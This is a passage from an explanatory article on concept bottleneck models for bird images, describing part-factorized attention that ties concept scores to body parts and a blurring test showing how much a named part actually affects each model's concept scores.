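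A builder can also tell the model where the parts are. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) gives each of 12 body parts its own summary of the image, and a fixed table determines which summary each concept uses. A throat-colour score can't use the wing's summary, for example. But the throat's summary might still draw on the wing, so training also pulls each summary towards the marked position of its part. Marking the parts on well under 1% of the training images gave about three quarters of the pointing accuracy that came from marking them all, and species accuracy hardly changed.

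This controls where the model takes its features from, but not everything those features contain. Ramachandram uses a vision transformer, a type of network that exchanges information between all parts of the image, so the features at the throat can contain information about the wing or the whole bird. A model could locate the throat correctly and still predict the throat's colour from the species. A tester would therefore also need to hide the throat and check whether the score changes.

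### Blurring the part

Saralajew and colleagues ran such a test on the most restricted model and on an embedding model, both trained on voted labels. They blurred the part each positive concept refers to, then compared the effect with that of blurring a random area or an unrelated part.

In the restricted model, blurring the part a concept names lowered the concept's score by 0.437 on average. Blurring an unrelated part lowered it by about 0.28, and blurring a random area by about 0.08. Most of the drop from blurring the named part came from head concepts, whose scores fell by 0.755 when the head was blurred. Scores for concepts about other parts fell by only 0.135 when those parts were blurred, as one would expect if the model often used the head to score them.

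Blurring the named part lowered the embedding model's scores by only 0.034. Blurring a random area lowered them by about 0.017 and blurring an unrelated part by about 0.031, so the named part affected the scores hardly more than an unrelated one did.

The restricted model's scores range from −1 to 1, and the embedding model's from 0 to 1. The models also use different backbones and crop the photographs differently. Saralajew and colleagues therefore compare the effects of blurring within each model, not between them. The embedding model's scores are probabilities, which change little near 0 or 1 even when the underlying logit changes a lot, so its internal response may be larger than 0.034 suggests. But a person inspecting the model would see the probability. In 19.4% of cases, blurring the named part changed the embedding model's species prediction, while the score for that part usually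 stayed almost the same.
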